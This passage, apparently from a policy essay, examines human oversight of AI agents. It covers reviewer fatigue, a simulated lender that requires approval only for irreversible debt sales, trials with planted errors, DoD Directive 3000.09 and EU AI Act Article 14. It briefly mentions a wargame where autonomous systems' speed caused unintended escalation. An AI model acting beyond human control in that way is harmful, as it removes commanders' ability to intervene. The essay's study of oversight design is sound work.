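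The sample was small, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers. All were regular users of agents, and most were experienced programmers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the researchers note that longer tasks might make live monitoring more important. The study is better evidence that these shortcuts exist than of how common they are. Since the participants probably understood agents better than most people, a designer shouldn't expect ordinary reviewers to be more careful.

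Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that such problems get worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer" through fatigue and loss of skill. They want developers to add friction at important moments, and employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognize fatigue. Friction takes time, and reviewers would soon click through a pause out of habit if it came before every action, so a designer should test where friction helps.

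### Approval only for irreversible actions, from model to use

Suppose the lender whose AI agent makes 300 proposals a day considers requiring approval only for irreversible actions. Sixty of the proposals would sell a debt to a collection firm, which the lender can't undo. The other 240 would restructure a loan or freeze an account, and those actions are reversible. The one reviewer has 96 seconds per proposal if all 300 need approval, or eight minutes if only the sales do.

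The simulation uses invented assumptions. In both groups, 3% of proposals are wrong. The reviewer catches 40% of errors in a 96-second review and 80% in an eight-minute review. A wrong sale costs 100 units, and a wrong reversible action costs 5 units to correct.

| | Wrong sales per day | Wrong reversible actions per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1.8 | 7.2 | 216 |
| Approve everything | 1.08 | 4.32 | 129.6 |
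| Approve only sales | 0.36 | 7.2 | 72 |

Requiring approval only for sales works best in the simulation unless a wrong reversible action costs more than 25 units. Software can undo a mistaken account freeze in seconds, but the borrower's rent payment may already have bounced. Nobody reviews reversible actions beforehand, so an error may last until the borrower complains. If the lender's records suggest that such errors often cost more than 25 units, the design needs changing before anyone tests it on people.

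A live-player trial would then replace the assumed catch rates with measured ones. If reviewers who approve everything really do catch 40% of errors, those who approve only sales must catch more than 48% for the new design to come out ahead. Suppose they catch 60 out of 100 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%, so the design narrowly passes. At 50 out of 100, the interval would include 48%, and the lender should stop or run a larger trial. (With only a few reviewers, the real uncertainty is wider, because one careless person may account for many of the misses.)

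The next stage is limited deployment, perhaps in one branch and only for small debts. The lender could hold each approved sale for a day so that it can still cancel. It should also check a sample of the reversible actions and undo some of them. It should stop at this stage if an action turns out to be on the wrong list, such as a freeze that triggers a report the lender can't withdraw. This stage is necessary because, as Reid and colleagues warn, the simplified simulations used to evaluate systems of agents differ widely from deployment.

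*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) proposes a principle of "justified delegation", under which an organization should widen what an agent may do only where evidence shows that it can trace the agent's actions, keep the agent's authority within bounds, detect failures, recover safely and maintain suitable human control. By this standard, a month without a known error isn't enough for the lender to include large debts. The lender would also need to show that its checks would have found an error and that it could have undone the damage. The paper presents the principle as a guide for judgement, not an established law.

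Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. One planted error each working day gives about 20 a month, which is enough to reveal a collapse in the catch rate but not a slow decline, so the lender should also check the rate over longer periods. If the rate falls below the level the design needs, the lender should suspend sales until it has fixed the problem. When there is a new version of the AI model, the lender should return the design to an earlier stage, because the old results may no longer apply.

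Organizations can easily neglect this last stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some projects were still at an early stage, but a team that postpones decisions about monitoring may build a system that doesn't record the data monitoring requires.

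### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, which roughly corresponds to having a person in the loop. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself once someone activates it counts as autonomous, even if an operator on the loop can override it.

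Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they don't target people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

A weapon must keep each engagement within the limits of time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A weapon that has lost its link can't get that input, so it must end any engagement it can't keep within the limits. It may continue an engagement that stays within them, so designers have to use simulations to test whether the limits are tight enough for a battlefield that changes while nobody can reach the weapon.

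Simulated evidence could support two parts of the process. Before fielding, the reviewing officials must verify that the weapon's interface, training and procedures have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. A live-player trial with planted false targets would be direct evidence of this. When the software changes after initial operational testing, the directive calls for automated tools such as modeling and simulation "whenever feasible" to check that critical safety features still work. The directive also requires realistic operational testing, so simulation can't replace field trials.

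The directive doesn't set a minimum standard for operator performance. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticizes it for not making clear what an appropriate level of judgement is or who determines it. The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. If a trial showed that operators reject 90% of false targets at ten engagements a minute and 50% at thirty, officials would have to decide whether either rate is good enough.

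These requirements may change soon. They were last updated in January 2023, according to a March primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new update within 90 days, or by early September, and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. Designers who rely on the 2023 wording should check whether a newer version has replaced it.

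The update could also widen the directive's scope. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that software that selects targets and directs weapons fits the directive's definition as well as any drone does, and that the new text should state this explicitly. Headquarters AI tools that could select targets and order attacks without further human input might then need the same senior review as a weapon.

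### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as software for judging people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, intervene, interpret the system's outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 doesn't apply to the weapons that Directive 3000.09 covers.

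The Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers need to check which date is in force for their kind of system.

Simulated evidence would be more useful for exposing a bad arrangement than for proving that one complies. If a queueing model shows that reviewers would have two seconds per decision, they clearly can't interpret the outputs, but even with eight minutes they might approve everything without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues make the related criticism that governance frameworks include little about whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision point.

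A live-player trial can measure most of what Article 14 requires, such as the share of planted anomalies that people notice, how often they accept wrong advice, and how quickly they can stop the system. A provider could include these results in its evidence of compliance, along with the workload at which it measured them. Results from trials with language models as reviewers would be much weaker evidence, since the article concerns what people can do.

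### Smaller staffs or more time for judgement

Military writers disagree about what to build with this evidence. Jensen and Strohmeyer, whose comparison of three staff designs relied on scores from language models, want smaller headquarters in which AI agents do much of the staff work, developed through repeated wargames. In CSIS's newer paper, Bondar and Mande don't discuss staff size, but they argue for experimenting now. A typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike takes three to six people per drone, which doesn't scale to thousands of drones, and the United States, they argue, can't learn as fast as Russia by deliberating. They want the experiments to take place in training exercises, with systematic study of where the systems fail.

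The paper's evidence is stronger on learning from users than on delegating decisions. Ukraine's Delta software grew from a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in 2016, and it improved as units asked for new functions. This history supports frequent trials with real users. But Delta is mainly used to share information and coordinate drones, so its success doesn't show that software should select targets. The paper is also inconsistent about Russia's lead, describing Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems but stating elsewhere that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

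The opposing view is that speed is the wrong goal and that judgement must stay with commanders. Wilcox and Metcalf, who watched an Army War College team cling to a flawed AI plan, think it is too early to reorganize staffs around AI agents. Scharre would keep a person as moral agent and fail-safe wherever there is time. A faster staff can reduce that time, and in RAND's wargame the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that developers of civilian AI agents mostly measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput and treat oversight as a separate matter.

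The two sides agree more than this suggests, since people make the final decisions in all three of Jensen and Strohmeyer's designs. They disagree about how many people need to examine a plan before the commander decides. A trial could test this by randomly assigning officers to large staffs without AI, large staffs with AI, and small staffs with AI. The large staffs with AI are needed to separate the effect of AI from the effect of staff size. Every team would receive plans or intelligence with planted flaws, and would lose its communications partway through.

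If the small staffs were faster but missed more flaws or recovered more slowly than the large staffs with AI, advocates of smaller headquarters should reconsider. If they did just as well, including on unfamiliar problems and after months of relying on AI, sceptics would have less reason to insist on large staffs.

A separate experiment should test the argument about speed. Two groups could receive the same AI plan, with one required to act on it at once and the other given the time the AI saved to review it. If the second group found many more flaws, commanders should use the saved time to think whenever the enemy allows it. If it found no more, extra time alone would be a weak safeguard, and the case for acting faster would be stronger.

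No simulation result would settle the whole disagreement. A lower error rate won't persuade someone who believes that only a person may decide to kill, and a commander facing an attack that lands in ten seconds can't use a review that takes a minute. Simulation can show how often such short deadlines occur and what is lost by requiring a human check in each case, but political and military leaders have to decide whether to accept that loss.
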